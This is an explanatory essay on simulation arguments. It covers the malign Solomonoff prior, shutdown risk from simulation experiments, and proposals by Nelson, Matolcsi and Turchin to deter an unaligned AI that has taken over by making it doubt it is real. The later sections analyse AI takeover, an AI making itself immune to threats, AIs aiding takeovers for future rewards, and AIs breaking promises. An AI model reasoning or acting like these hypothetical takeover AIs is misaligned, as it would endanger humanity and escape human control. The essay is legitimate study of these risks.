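In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Hanson proposed a third response, now known as the *leverage penalty*. Very few people can decide the fate of a trillion others, so the probability you assign to being one of them should fall as fast as the stakes rise. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objects that this could penalize such claims even when they are probable enough to take seriously. Someone who really could save a trillion lives might need an absurd amount of evidence before she acted.

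### Hosts that study turning points

The responses above are meant to make small imbalances harmless. But some imbalances may be large, if some kinds of host are much more common than others.

The paperclip maximizer in *Our Reality* would be one such host. It samples the superintelligences that species like ours build because it expects to meet similar ones as it spreads through space. This helps it estimate what its rivals will want, how much to spend on weapons, and whether it can trade with them before they meet. It would concentrate on the period just before a species creates a superintelligence. *Our Reality* claims this would explain why we seem to live so close to such a turning point, why we see no aliens, and why nobody outside has stepped in to prevent suffering.

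The post also lists reasons it might be wrong. Superintelligences might be able to predict one another without simulations, or might be so rare that they never expect to meet. Simulations detailed enough for the purpose might not contain conscious people. A commenter adds that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule, and that a much cruder simulation of humanity might be enough to predict what kind of AI it would build.

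Even if the post is right, it isn't clear what the inhabitants should do differently. A host that wants to know what unsimulated species would do has to leave its simulated ones alone, because rewards and punishments that unsimulated species don't receive would make the sample less accurate. Evidence for such hosts is therefore evidence that nobody is rewarding or punishing the inhabitants. One commenter says he would follow roughly the same policy whether or not he was simulated.

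The inhabitants' conduct could still matter outside, as it does in the tribute example. If the host finds that species like ours tend to produce aggressive superintelligences, it may arm itself against them, or it may look for ways to trade if they tend to be cooperative. That would give inhabitants who care about the originals a reason to build something worth trading with, but most people who care about their own future already have that reason.

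### Hosts that want to change a prediction

Other hosts might simulate someone in order to influence a decision. This possibility comes from work on the *Solomonoff prior*, or universal prior, an idealized method of prediction that nobody could carry out exactly. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far. A program *L* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so a program 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. The method predicts the next piece of data by taking the weighted average of the programs' predictions. A program's running time doesn't affect its weight.

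In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior may be "malign". Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument in steps:

1. Some very short programs describe whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent life may evolve in some of these.
2. A civilization in such a universe could work out that people elsewhere are using the prior to make important decisions.
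3. By simulating those people's universe, it could make its own program output the same data that they observe. The program would then predict well and keep its weight.
4. When an important decision came up, the civilization could change the output so that the prediction served its own aims.

The people using the prior are in the inhabitants' position, because their observations might come from an ordinary universe or from a simulation. The civilization is both host and outside actor. It doesn't need to send a message, because a good enough predictor will work out what such a civilization would want.

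Xu's rough estimate suggests that describing a universe full of schemers would add little to the length of a program that fits the observations leading up to an important decision. A universe that follows the rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, might take about 16 bytes to describe, including a starting pattern and a way to read out data. Xu allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The observations might contain at least a million bytes of information, so any program that fits them will already be long.

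An obvious objection is that civilizations want different things, so their influences on a decision should cancel out on average, and if they realize this they may not try to influence it at all. Xu replies that the weights are probably far from equal. If two civilizations have opposite aims and one's universe takes 20 more bits to describe, that civilization has about a million times less influence. The inhabitants of the simplest universe where anyone cares about the decision could therefore determine it almost alone.

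Even outside parties with equal influence might not cancel each other out. In Xu's example, a hundred such civilizations could each decide to act with a probability of 1%. On average, each would get a hundredth of the resources at stake, which might be worth having. They might also bargain with one another and all push in the same direction.

### Does this affect ordinary reasoners?

In a review posted under Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the problem doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior. In her story, a being of godlike intelligence wakes up in a chalk circle with no memories, and seven wizards explain that they summoned her to save their world from monsters. The being soon sees how to do it, but she can't explain why she is the summoned being and not a wizard, a milkmaid or a patch of seawater.

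The being studies what kinds of civilization are likely to arise in simple universes and concludes that many of them would want to simulate someone in exactly her position, so that she would believe she was in their simulation. This explains why she is who she is. She decides that the simulators are her true summoners and sets out to do what they want instead of saving the wizards.

According to Kosoy, the being is vulnerable because she favors simple explanations, is clever enough to estimate what simulators want, and needs theories that explain *her own observations* and not just the world. An ordinary theory of the world must also specify where the observer is in it, which takes a lot of extra information. The simulation theory can leave out much of that information, because simulators would pick out the important decision-maker themselves. The theory would be much less convincing to the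 milkmaid, whom nobody has a reason to influence.

A commenter doubts that people reason like this, and is confident no argument about distant universes could persuade him to stab his family. The person replying asks him to imagine being highly confident that they would all go to heaven if he did and to hell if he didn't. People already do counterintuitive things because they believe a god will reward or punish them, so they may resist arguments about distant universes because they find them hard to believe, and a more powerful reasoner might not find them hard to believe.

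In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) partly accepts the argument after originally rejecting it. The Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that a predictor must be part of the world it predicts, so it may give too much weight to theories that explain why the predictor's observations come from an intelligent being's point of view. Wyeth compares this to arguing that because you are a thinking being and not a rock, a thinking being who takes a personal interest in you must have made the universe.

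Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work in practice. The other universe has to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have plenty of computing power, and contain beings who care a great deal about influencing other universes. Those beings may also have to coordinate with their competitors. And each time an important decision passes without interference, the theory that someone was about to interfere becomes less likely.

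Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, argued that this loss needn't build up, because simulators could abandon each simulation after interfering and start a new one from a point before any interference. Dai also expects a predictor to have a strong motive to work out which way the simulators would push, instead of assuming that they cancel out. Wyeth replies that the theory must also specify *when* the interference happens. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the threat should eventually fade, though it could last for many years.

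Another dispute is whether the distant civilization could control its program's output at all. In the discussion under *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen objects that beings inside a program can't observe which parts of their world it outputs, so they can only guess, however intelligent they are. Christiano answers that they could make many guesses at once, by running extreme physics experiments, building enormous structures and setting up vast numbers of cameras. They don't have to be right very often, because the rival explanation, in which a program happens to read out the data from one particular camera on Earth, is also very unlikely.

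Another objection, from a critic quoted in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the simulators would have to understand a predictor well enough to control it while using much less computation than the predictor. The reply is that gaps like this are very common, since some methods of solving a problem are far more efficient than others.

### Acting on what is at stake

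The inhabitants might accept that they are probably in such a simulation and still behave normally. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, which contains the Oracle story, gives an example. Its author thinks hosts would be especially interested in how people reason about simulations, so he believes he is probably in a short simulation that will end when he finishes writing his post. He thinks there is a decent chance that a message of thanks will appear in the sky first, but he wouldn't bet $100 on it because the money would be worthless if he won.

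The same reasoning covers most decisions for someone who wants to do as much good as possible. Suppose she is 99.9% sure that she is in a small simulation, but her choice would matter a million times as much if she weren't. The unsimulated case then gets about a thousand times as much weight in her decision (0.001 × 1,000,000 against 0.999 × 1), so she should act almost as if she were certain that she isn't simulated.

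This depends on the stakes being smaller inside the simulation, but a host with a huge universe could reward simulated people with a large share of it. The post argues that decisions by unsimulated people in that universe would matter even more. That is plausible on average, but a large enough promised reward would bring back Pascal's mugging. The post also says it has no good answer for selfish people, who may care very much about what happens to them in a small simulation.

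A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests refusing to be influenced, as a policy-based theorist refuses a selective threatener, so that simulators have no reason to try. Another commenter doubts that this is possible. The inhabitants in the tribute example can refuse because they have read a demand and know what it is. But someone whose beliefs simulators have shaped may never notice a demand, and may just expect one of her options to turn out badly.

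## Should the inhabitants avoid acts that might end the simulation?

A host can matter to the inhabitants without rewarding, punishing or persuading anyone, because it can shut down their simulation. In 2002, Bostrom ranked such a shutdown as the third most probable cause of human extinction. Here the host is also the outside actor, and it responds to what the inhabitants do only by stopping the simulation or letting it run.

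In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene argues that we could cause a shutdown by running large numbers of ancestor-simulations or by doing physics experiments to find out whether our world is a simulation.

Greene mainly has in mind a host that does research. To find out what caused the First World War, for example, researchers with enough computing power could rerun the period a great many times with different starting conditions and look for patterns. Somebody who only wanted to be entertained by the war would need just a few runs. Greene therefore thinks that if we live in a simulation, it is at least as likely to be for research as for entertainment. Such a host might stop the simulation for these reasons:

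| | We run many simulations | We discover that we are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| What the host wants | To run many histories on a finite computer | To learn how unsimulated people would behave |
| What it has to notice | A surge in the computing power our world uses | The discovery and its effect on our history |
| Why it would stop | Our world uses up resources that other runs need | Our history no longer resembles an unsimulated one |

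### Simulations inside the simulation

The host's computer has to do all the work of any computer inside the simulation. If our world ran a billion ancestor-simulations, and each of those worlds did the same, the demand on the host's computer would grow without limit. Programmers today usually terminate a runaway program. A host could instead alter our world, perhaps by making our computers fail or making us lose interest in simulations, but then it would no longer learn what unsimulated people do.

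We would face the same problem with our own simulations. Greene says that if we programmed them to end before their inhabitants could start simulations, we would have evidence that somebody had programmed our world the same way. We have the most reason to think we are simulated when we are about to run such simulations.

Greene illustrates the decision with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past. A simulated Margaret can't tell that she is simulated. If she runs the program, her simulation ends and she dies. If she doesn't, she lives out a normal life. Greene assigns running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is the original and −1 if she is simulated. Not running it has a value of 0 in either case.

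An evidential theorist doesn't run the program, because running it would be strong evidence that she is a copy. If a causal theorist expects to run it, she should think that the original Margaret runs it too, so she is probably one of the millions of copies and running it would kill her. If she expects not to run it, she should think that there are no copies, so running it would be safe. Either plan therefore gives her a reason to abandon it, whereas in the tribute example each plan gave a causal theorist a reason to keep to it.

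A causal theorist has a stable plan if she can randomize and counts every possible Margaret equally. With a million copies, she should run the program with a probability of one in a million, because she is then as likely to be the original as a copy. For a policy-based theorist, the answer depends on whose payoffs count, as it did with the button that makes a thousand copies. A policy of running the program gives the original a gain of 1 and kills all the copies.

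If nearly all civilizations concluded that they shouldn't run ancestor-simulations, there would be hardly any, and we would probably not be in one. Greene accepts this conclusion, which amounts to a new argument for the second of Bostrom's three propositions. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, object that our simulators could be aliens who don't reason as we do, and that if there are many civilizations, some would accept the risk.

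We are much less certain than Margaret about what a host would do. Greene replies that scientists don't run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, physicists checked whether its collisions could be dangerous. Greene thinks that if they had found even a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, only extreme rewards could have justified going ahead.

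Turchin and colleagues rank overloading the host's computer as the most probable cause of a shutdown. They cite the Bitcoin network, which they estimate performed about 10²³ operations per second in 2019. But the planet-sized computer in Bostrom's argument could do that with less than a billionth of a billionth of its capacity. Greene also says that ordinary computing needs a limited and predictable amount of power, unlike simulations that can contain further simulations. Bostrom suggests that a host might handle excessive demand without shutting down the simulation, either by preventing a civilization from using too much computing power or by ending the civilization without ending the people in it.

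### Experiments that look for signs of a simulation

The physicist Martin Savage and two colleagues proposed the best-known test for a simulation in 2012. If a simulation divides space into a grid, the grid might leave a pattern in high-energy cosmic rays. *The Search for Technosignatures* also mentions looking for rounding errors in the laws of physics. According to IFLScience's *Controversial physicists say they are about to test whether we're living in a simulation*, a team that raised money on Kickstarter says it is running tests at a university in California.

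Turchin and colleagues describe a test that somebody has already done. Radiation sometimes flips bits in computer memory. If the radiation were hitting the host's computer, moving one of our computers underground shouldn't change its error rate. The error rate fell underground, so the radiation was in our world.

In a 2019 newspaper essay, reposted in ISPR's *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Greene calls the results of such tests "interesting only when they are dangerous". Greene compares the tests to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If the gun doesn't fire, you have weak evidence that it is empty, and if it does, you learn that it was loaded but die. An experiment that finds nothing likewise tells us little, because a host could have programmed any observation we might make. One that revealed the simulation could change the course of our history and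 make it useless to a host studying unsimulated people.

Philosophical arguments don't risk ending the simulation, since unsimulated people would think of them too. The world has survived more than twenty years of open discussion of the simulation argument, but Turchin and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence that hosts tolerate such talk, because nobody would be around to notice if the world had ended.

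### Would the host let us find out?

In *Don't Fear The Simulators* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander replies to Greene's essay. He argues that a host can react to our discovery only if it is watching us, and that a host able to simulate billions of people can also understand everything it sees, including newspaper articles announcing the experiment years ahead. It could correct the flaw in the simulation or make the equipment show a false result. Alexander adds that a host running millions of worlds has probably seen the same experiment tried in many of them and would have dealt with the problem by now.

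A host that falsifies results makes the experiment safer but less useful as a test, because we would never see the interesting result. This idea also assumes that the host is paying attention. A commenter who ran hundreds of thousands of simulations as a graduate student says that nobody watches each one, although a few automatic checks might stop a run that has gone badly wrong. A host like that might not learn of our discovery until the run was over.

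The danger therefore comes mainly from a host that notices the discovery but doesn't prevent it. Such a host could still rewind the simulation and correct the flaw, but another commenter points out that this wouldn't help you if the host rewound to before you were born.

However, an automatic check could easily detect a surge in computing, and the host couldn't remove the surge by falsifying a measurement. Alexander considers this the more serious risk, but expects superintelligent AIs to be able to advise us by the time it matters.

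In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom also says that hosts could falsify the results. He doubts that they would use a uniform grid, because filling the whole observable universe with one would waste an enormous amount of computing power. Generating convincing impressions for each person would take less. But he agrees with Greene that if an experiment could show whether we are simulated, we probably shouldn't do it.

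### Would a discovery ruin the research?

*Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes* (Braddon-Mitchell and Latham, 2024) is the most detailed reply in a philosophy journal. It gives several arguments, each meant to work even if the previous ones fail.

They begin by suggesting that our hosts may be simulated too. If there are three layers of reality, counting the unsimulated one, they put the chance that our hosts are unsimulated at 50%, and the chance is lower with more layers. Hosts who suspected that they were simulated would want to know what happens when a civilization discovers that it is simulated. Such hosts might even shut down worlds that seemed unlikely ever to discover this.

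The 50% figure assumes that we are equally likely to be in either simulated layer. If computing power is scarce, most simulated worlds may never run simulations of their own, and nearly all simulated worlds could be in the layer directly below the unsimulated world.

Braddon-Mitchell and Latham also argue that the discovery would change very little. People would still have to deal with wars, pandemics and climate change, and many already believe that somebody created the world. A host interested in such matters could keep using the simulation. This is probably their strongest argument, because Greene's host stops the simulation only if the discovery has a large effect on history.

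If discovering that we were simulated did have a large effect, they say, the simulation could still be informative. Unsimulated scientists might mistakenly convince everyone that their world was simulated, and a host could learn what would happen next by watching us. This argument applies to a host that is curious about such mistakes. But if a thousand simulated worlds all made the discovery, and unsimulated civilizations hardly ever made the mistake, those thousand histories would be a poor guide to what unsimulated civilizations usually do.

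A final argument is that caution can't settle whether to run an experiment that might end the simulation, because a host might also shut us down for *not* running it. As with hosts who reward or punish, the two possibilities cancel out only if they are equally likely.

### A danger without a demand

The host in Greene's argument sends no message, makes no demand and gains nothing from being obeyed, so the main reason for refusing in the tribute example doesn't apply. Someone who threatens only towns that are likely to pay will leave alone a town that would refuse. But a civilization that resolves to do the experiment regardless doesn't make a shutdown any less likely, because the host was never trying to influence its choice. Avoiding the experiment is more like staying off thin ice than like paying tribute, and it doesn't encourage anyone to ask for more.

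The lack of a warning isn't reassuring either. Raiders have to say what they want, but a research host that announced its rules would spoil its own data. The inhabitants can only guess at those rules, and Greene bases his guesses on how people program computers now.

The raiders and a shutdown also harm different people. The raiders burn the originals' town, while a shutdown kills only the copies, so an inhabitant who was sure she was an original could ignore the risk of a shutdown.

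Causal and evidential theorists should usually agree about the physics experiments. Running an experiment doesn't affect how many simulations there are, so unlike Margaret's choice, it isn't evidence about whether you are in a simulation. A policy-based theorist will agree with them if she weights the originals and the copies by how likely she is to be each. They can then decide by comparing the experiments' risks and benefits.

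### How large does the risk have to be?

Let *c* be the credence that an experiment would cause a shutdown, *B* its benefit and *L* the loss from a shutdown. The inhabitants should skip the experiment if *cL* is greater than *B*, that is, if

*c* > *B* / *L*.

Suppose the experiment would do as much good as saving 1,000 lives, and a shutdown would kill 8 billion people. The expected harm then outweighs the benefit if the risk of causing a shutdown is above one in 8 million. The 0.001% risk in Greene's collider example is 80 times that threshold.

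To estimate *c*, multiply the probability that we are simulated, the probability that the experiment would then expose the simulation unless the host interfered, and the probability that the host would let this happen and then stop. The first figure below is the one third that follows from treating Bostrom's three propositions as equally likely, and the others are made up:

| View of the experiment | Simulated | Would expose it | Host allows it, then stops | *c* | Expected deaths |
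|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greene's worry taken seriously | 1/3 | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1 in 3,000 | 2.7 million |
| Hosts rarely use detectable grids | 1/3 | 1/10,000 | 1/10 | 1 in 300,000 | 27,000 |
| They also nearly always hide them | 1/3 | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 | 1 in 300 million | 27 |

The experiment is worth doing only on the last view. None of these conclusions would change if the chance that we are simulated were a tenth instead of a third, so the inhabitants' guesses about how hosts behave matter more here than the simulation argument does.

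Some physicists would set the first figure to zero. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that no algorithm could reproduce all the truths of physics, so our universe can't be a simulation. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that this conclusion follows only if nature performs computations that no ordinary computer can, and nobody has found a physical process that does. Even if no algorithm could reproduce all the truths of physics, a host would only have to reproduce what people observe.

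A host might punish *inaction*, and subtracting the probability of this from *c* accounts for it. If that probability were half of *c*, the expected loss in the middle row would still be about 13,000 lives.

The size of *L* is also open to dispute. Including 8 trillion future people would lower the threshold to one in 8 billion. But a host that readily stops simulations would probably have stopped this one before most of those people were born. Saad (2023) points out in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* that even a tiny constant annual risk of shutdown greatly reduces the expected value of the far future. At 0.1% a year, a world has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000.

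Saad also considers whether a shutdown could sometimes be the better outcome, for example if the future would otherwise contain vast suffering. He warns against trying to cause one too soon, because waiting might reveal a better option. If many groups can act alone, there is also the danger that one of them misjudges and ends the world for everybody. If a hundred groups each had a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance of at least one doing so would be over 99%.

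## Can the same structure be used to restrain a powerful agent?

In most of the cases so far, the possible inhabitants of a simulation are people. Several writers have proposed reversing the roles, so that the inhabitant is a powerful AI that has escaped human control, and people or their descendants are both host and outside actor. If the AI can't tell whether its world is real, it might spare the people in it because of how a host might respond.

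### Nelson's promise

In a 2007 mailing list post, Rolf Nelson proposed using a simulation to restrain a rogue AI. As Turchin (2021) explains in *Message to Any Future AI*, the proposal assumes that people will eventually build either a friendly AI, which protects them, or a rogue AI, which may destroy them. Nelson promised that if they built a friendly one, he would have it recreate the rogue AI they might have built instead and run it in a simulation. If the rogue AI destroyed the simulated humanity, the friendly AI would switch it off. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't rule out being the simulated one, so it might leave people alone.

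In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson recognizes Elga's Dr. Evil case as a forerunner. But Dr. Evil and his duplicate live in the same world, whereas the real rogue AI exists only if people fail and the simulated one only if they succeed. Elga's indifference principle doesn't apply across different possible worlds, so the AI's credence that it is simulated depends partly on how likely it thinks people were to succeed.

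Nelson also made a more general promise that if he had access to a friendly AI in 2050, he would ask it which promise he could have made in 2007 would have influenced a rogue AI the most, and would then act as if he had made that one. Turchin points out that a rogue AI might doubt that Nelson would have such access, that a friendly AI could model the rogue AI, or that anyone would ever build a friendly AI.

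Nelson called the idea a possible "last line of defense" and listed six ways it could fail:

1. The AI destroys the world before it gets around to considering that it might be simulated.
2. Its reasoning is flawed in a way that makes it reject the idea.
3. Its creators, who believe their own world is real, program it to assume the same.
4. It develops through an evolutionary process that favors acting as if the world is real.
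5. It uses something like evidential decision theory and decides to make many simulated copies of itself.
6. Its goals refer only to things outside any simulation, or include never letting rewards or punishments manipulate it.

In the first four cases, Nelson considers the AI irrational, because AIs in its position would on average achieve more of their goals if they took the possibility seriously, but its irrationality wouldn't stop it from killing people. The fifth case resembles Dr. Evil filling his battlestation with protective brains in vats. Nelson thought the plan to restrain the AI would probably fail but might be worth trying because of the stakes.

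### Making itself deaf

A forum commenter raised another problem. Before looking at the outside world, a rogue AI could modify itself so that it couldn't understand threats of this kind. People who later simulated it would find that it had already done this, so threatening it would be pointless.

Someone replied that this fails if people intend to carry out the threat against deaf AIs too. Suppose a real AI has a 95% chance of achieving its goals if it can use the whole Earth, and a 90% chance if it spares the people there. A deaf AI always uses the whole Earth, so it has a 95% chance if it is real and none if it is simulated, because the host then switches it off. If it assigns probability *r* to being real, its overall chance is 0.95*r*. An AI that listens has a 90% chance whether it is real or simulated. So becoming deaf is worthwhile only if *r* is above about 0.95.

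This reply requires people to be fixed threateners, in the sense used earlier. If they simulate only the AIs they expect to frighten, an AI can escape by making itself unresponsive to threats. But people who have built a friendly AI are already safe, and they gain nothing by punishing a simulation of an AI that never existed in their world. For the threat to work, a rogue AI has to believe they would do it anyway because of a promise somebody made decades earlier.

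### Paying instead of punishing

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) replaces the punishment with a reward. Suppose humanity builds an *aligned* superintelligence (one that does what people want) and settles much of the universe. Humanity then runs many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of them, an unaligned AI takes over, and the hosts watch what it does.

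To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It must also change its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all this, the hosts reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, on condition that it doesn't torture anyone there. If it harms people or starts investigating whether it is simulated, the hosts stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on.

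The simulations have to fool only a young AI, one just capable enough to take over, because it must change its code before it becomes clever enough to see through them. If the AI is real, it can conquer the rest of the universe and will gradually become confident that nobody is simulating it, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

A promise from the AI wouldn't be enough. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it if it didn't. The AI can avoid this problem by changing its own code, if the change lasts. To ensure that, it has to solve much the same problem its creators failed to solve, which is how to give an AI lasting goals. Matolcsi expects the AI to want a solution anyway before it builds more capable successors.

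Matolcsi says this is a trade, not a threat. A simulated AI that refuses still gets a comfortable retirement, and without the scheme it wouldn't have existed. He admits that the word "bamboozle" in the title is misleading, because people who succeed in one world are giving up resources to save people who fail in another. Anyone who wants the greatest total good may think the trade is a bad deal, since it gives up several planets to save one. Matolcsi would make it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

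### How much the payment has to be

Suppose the AI wants as many planets as possible, and its credence that it is in one of these simulations is *c*. Sparing the people gains it ten planets if it is simulated and costs it one if it is real. It should spare them if

10*c* > 1 − *c*,

which is true whenever *c* is above 1/11, or about 9%. At a credence of 20%, it expects to gain 1.2 planets by sparing them. If the hosts paid 1,000 planets, a credence of just over 0.1% would be enough.

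An AI that leaves Earth alone may give up more than one planet, because it could launch its spacecraft sooner if it turned the whole Earth into a factory. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for competition from aliens, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. He thinks enough people would contribute to raise one part in ten million, ten times that amount.

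The credence *c* depends on how often people succeed. Let *w* be the share of worlds in which they build an aligned AI, and let *T* be the number of planets each of those worlds pays out in total. An AI that wants the most planets across all worlds gains *wT* by sparing people and loses 1 − *w*. The payment is large enough if

*T* > (1 − *w*) / *w*.

| Share of worlds where people succeed | Planets each successful world must pay to save one |
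|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | More than 1 |
| 1 in 10 | More than 9 |
| 1 in a million | About a million |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | About 4 × 10²² |

This formula doesn't include the number of simulations. A million simulations that each reward the AI with ten planets are worth as much to it as one that rewards it with ten million. Several commenters on the post make this point, and one concludes that creating lots of simulations wouldn't improve humanity's bargaining position. Matolcsi agrees that this is true of an AI that reasons this way, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will. A less sophisticated AI might be swayed by the thought that it is *probably* simulated, and running more simulations would take few resources compared with the rewards.

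Whether more simulations should affect an AI's credence that it is simulated depends on the earlier dispute about self-locating belief. An AI that accepts the self-indication assumption, which favors worlds containing more minds like its own, will become more confident that it is simulated as the number of simulations grows. An AI that rejects the assumption may keep its credence at *w* however many there are. If it does, the size of each reward matters instead, and a single enormous reward would influence it more than many small ones.

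### Do worlds succeed and fail together?

Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, had already criticized ideas like this in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, where he argues against the suggestion that a paperclip maximizer would, for game-theoretic reasons, leave humanity a few stars. Matolcsi thinks the essay refutes only weaker proposals, such as threatening the AI or asking for half the universe while offering less in return. Soares responded at length in the comments on Matolcsi's post.

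His main objection is that successes and failures are correlated. He thinks in terms of the branches of a quantum multiverse, in which every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success might mean that it succeeds in 20% of branches. Or she might mean that there is a 20% chance that aligning an AI is easy enough for nearly every branch to succeed, and an 80% chance that it is so hard that nearly every branch fails. If it is that hard, almost no branch can rescue the others.

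The last row of the table covers the case where our branch would have needed 75 coincidences, each with even odds, to succeed. Only one in 2⁷⁵ similar branches would then succeed. To save one planet, that branch would have to give up more planets than there are stars within its reach.

Matolcsi finds such long odds implausible, since a war that stopped chip production, for example, could give researchers more time. He also thinks the odds conflict with Soares's choice of career. If 75 lucky coincidences couldn't save the world, one person's work probably couldn't either, and Soares would do more good by buying bed nets to prevent malaria. Another commenter adds that if one researcher reduces the risk by just one part in ten billion, and chance events decades ago determined whether that researcher would be born, then a little luck can change the odds by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵.

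Soares replies that he doesn't know which kind of world he is in, and that his work matters in worlds where the outcome is still open. He agrees that 75 coincidences would probably be enough if they could occur as far back as fifty years ago, because different people would then have been born. But the further back two branches separated, the less reason the survivors have to see the victims as versions of themselves, and the more doomed populations they would have to choose among.

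Matolcsi thinks the rescuers could be any civilization similar enough to have had the same idea, not just close relatives. He also suggests that hosts could simulate societies less competent than their own. An AI that had easily defeated a badly organized humanity would then have to consider that better organized people might be running the simulation. This helps only if such people exist in enough worlds, and nobody knows how many worlds have them.

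### Would anyone else offer more?

The AI may also receive better offers. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI in our branch turns its last planet into staples. A paperclip maximizer with one planet to spare would accept the offer that yields the most paperclips rather than leave people living there.

Matolcsi answers that an AI that wants as many planets as possible wouldn't give up two to get one, whereas many people would give up far more than one planet to save the Earth. His answer is persuasive for an AI that wants our planet only as raw material, but a rival bidder might have its own reasons for wanting people dead. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises the possibility that an AI would help with a takeover because it expects future AIs to reward it. Those future AIs would be using Matolcsi's method,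 which is meant to protect people, to encourage a takeover.

One commenter suggests that a victorious AI could run many simulations that take little compute, in which young AIs take over and nothing happens to them. With enough of these, a young AI would be confident that no human host was watching. But that alone wouldn't change the best choice for an AI that maximizes expected planets. Suppose sparing people gains the AI 10 planets if a human host is simulating it and loses it 1 planet if it is real, and it initially gives these possibilities 20% and 80% credence. If it comes to think there is a 90% chance that it is in one of the victorious AI's simulations, those credences fall to 2% and 8%. Sparing people then has an expected gain of 0.2 planets and an expected loss of 0.08, so the AI should still spare them. To change that, the victorious AI would have to reward the simulated AIs for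 harming people.

### How much do the copies matter to the AI?

Soares also argues that the scheme fails whether or not the AI cares about its copies. If it cares only about how many paperclips the real universe contains, the number of copies doesn't matter, as the formula above implies. If it cares about what happens to a typical copy of itself, the scheme makes it worse off. Without simulations, it exists only as a real AI that owns a universe, but with a million of them, nearly all its copies are in a test and can hope for ten planets at most. It would prefer that people never ran the simulations, so it has a reason to refuse the deal and discourage people from running them.

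The second argument depends on whether the AI cares about the average value of its copies' lives or the total. The same question arose in the case of the woman whose button creates a thousand poorly paid copies of herself. An AI that cares about the total may be glad of a million extra copies, provided that each has a life worth living. Matolcsi wants to guarantee that each does, partly for moral reasons and partly so that the AI won't regard the arrangement as a threat.

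An AI that cares mainly about its own survival might be easier to influence, since one planet hardly matters to it and the hosts can switch it off. Matolcsi would ask more of such an AI, which would be certain to survive in a simulation only if it handed power to a successor that serves people. If it only left people alone, it would have a 50% chance of surviving, and if it harmed them, at most 25%. He concedes that the AI might instead conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and grant every copy eternal life. This is the fifth failure on Nelson's list, and Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about it.

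### An objection that Soares withdrew

Soares also objected that the survivors wouldn't know which AIs to make offers to. One AI might want paperclips and another golden obelisks, and the survivors would have trouble working out which kind had destroyed a particular world, so most of their offers would go to AIs that had never existed.

Matolcsi replied that they don't need to know. Suppose a real AI wants paperclips and a simulated one wants corkscrews. Neither knows whether it is the real one, but both know that only the simulated one will get ten planets for giving up one. So both have a reason to give up a planet, even though the hosts have never heard of the paperclip maximizer. The argument depends on each kind of AI being about as common in the simulations as in reality.

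Matolcsi offered a bet on the question, with judges to decide it. While they were settling the terms, Soares conceded that this part of his argument was wrong. He still thinks the scheme amounts to selling humanity to whichever aliens are nearby, who could just as well offer the AI a star for its human captives without simulating anything. Some aliens might buy people out of kindness, but others would have purposes of their own, so he expects any survivors to have a strange future that may not be a nice one.

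### Will the descendants pay?

The payment has the same weakness as Nelson's threat, because the people who would have to make it would already be safe. In the comments, Wei Dai argues that nobody alive today can bind them. He compares Matolcsi's pledge to a child's vow to spend all his future earnings on comic books. Matolcsi replies that an adult might well honor a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his earnings that way. Another commenter argues that a young AI wouldn't know whether people would pay, so it would put the chance at 50% and still want the deal.

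Matolcsi lists several other ways the plan could fail. An AI in a hurry to take over might kill a great many people, because being first would matter more to it than losing part of its reward. The AI might want something so horrible that no decent host would provide it. Or it might refuse to give up a real planet for hypothetical ones.

An AI could also use the hosts' ethics to work out that it isn't in a simulation. Matolcsi wouldn't create a simulated AI whose life was constant misery, so an AI in that condition could infer that it was real and had nothing to gain by sparing anyone. Simulating people raises a further problem, because they could suffer. Matolcsi would prefer them to be unconscious or played by actors from outside. Failing that, he would give them an afterlife good enough to make up for their suffering.

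If the argument should persuade an AI that it is probably simulated, it should persuade people that they probably are too. Matolcsi accepts this, but in such a simulation the AI is the one being tested, and he can't think of anything people should do differently.

Turchin's article is a message to future AIs that gives about forty arguments for sparing humanity, including the possibility that somebody is testing the AIs. He asks an AI to devote a millionth of its resources to people, which for an AI that controlled a galaxy would mean the energy of about 100,000 stars. He also argues that an AI should spare people because it can reverse that decision later but can't reverse killing them. He estimates that publishing the message improves humanity's chances by roughly one percent, though the article doesn't derive the figure.

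### Karma tests

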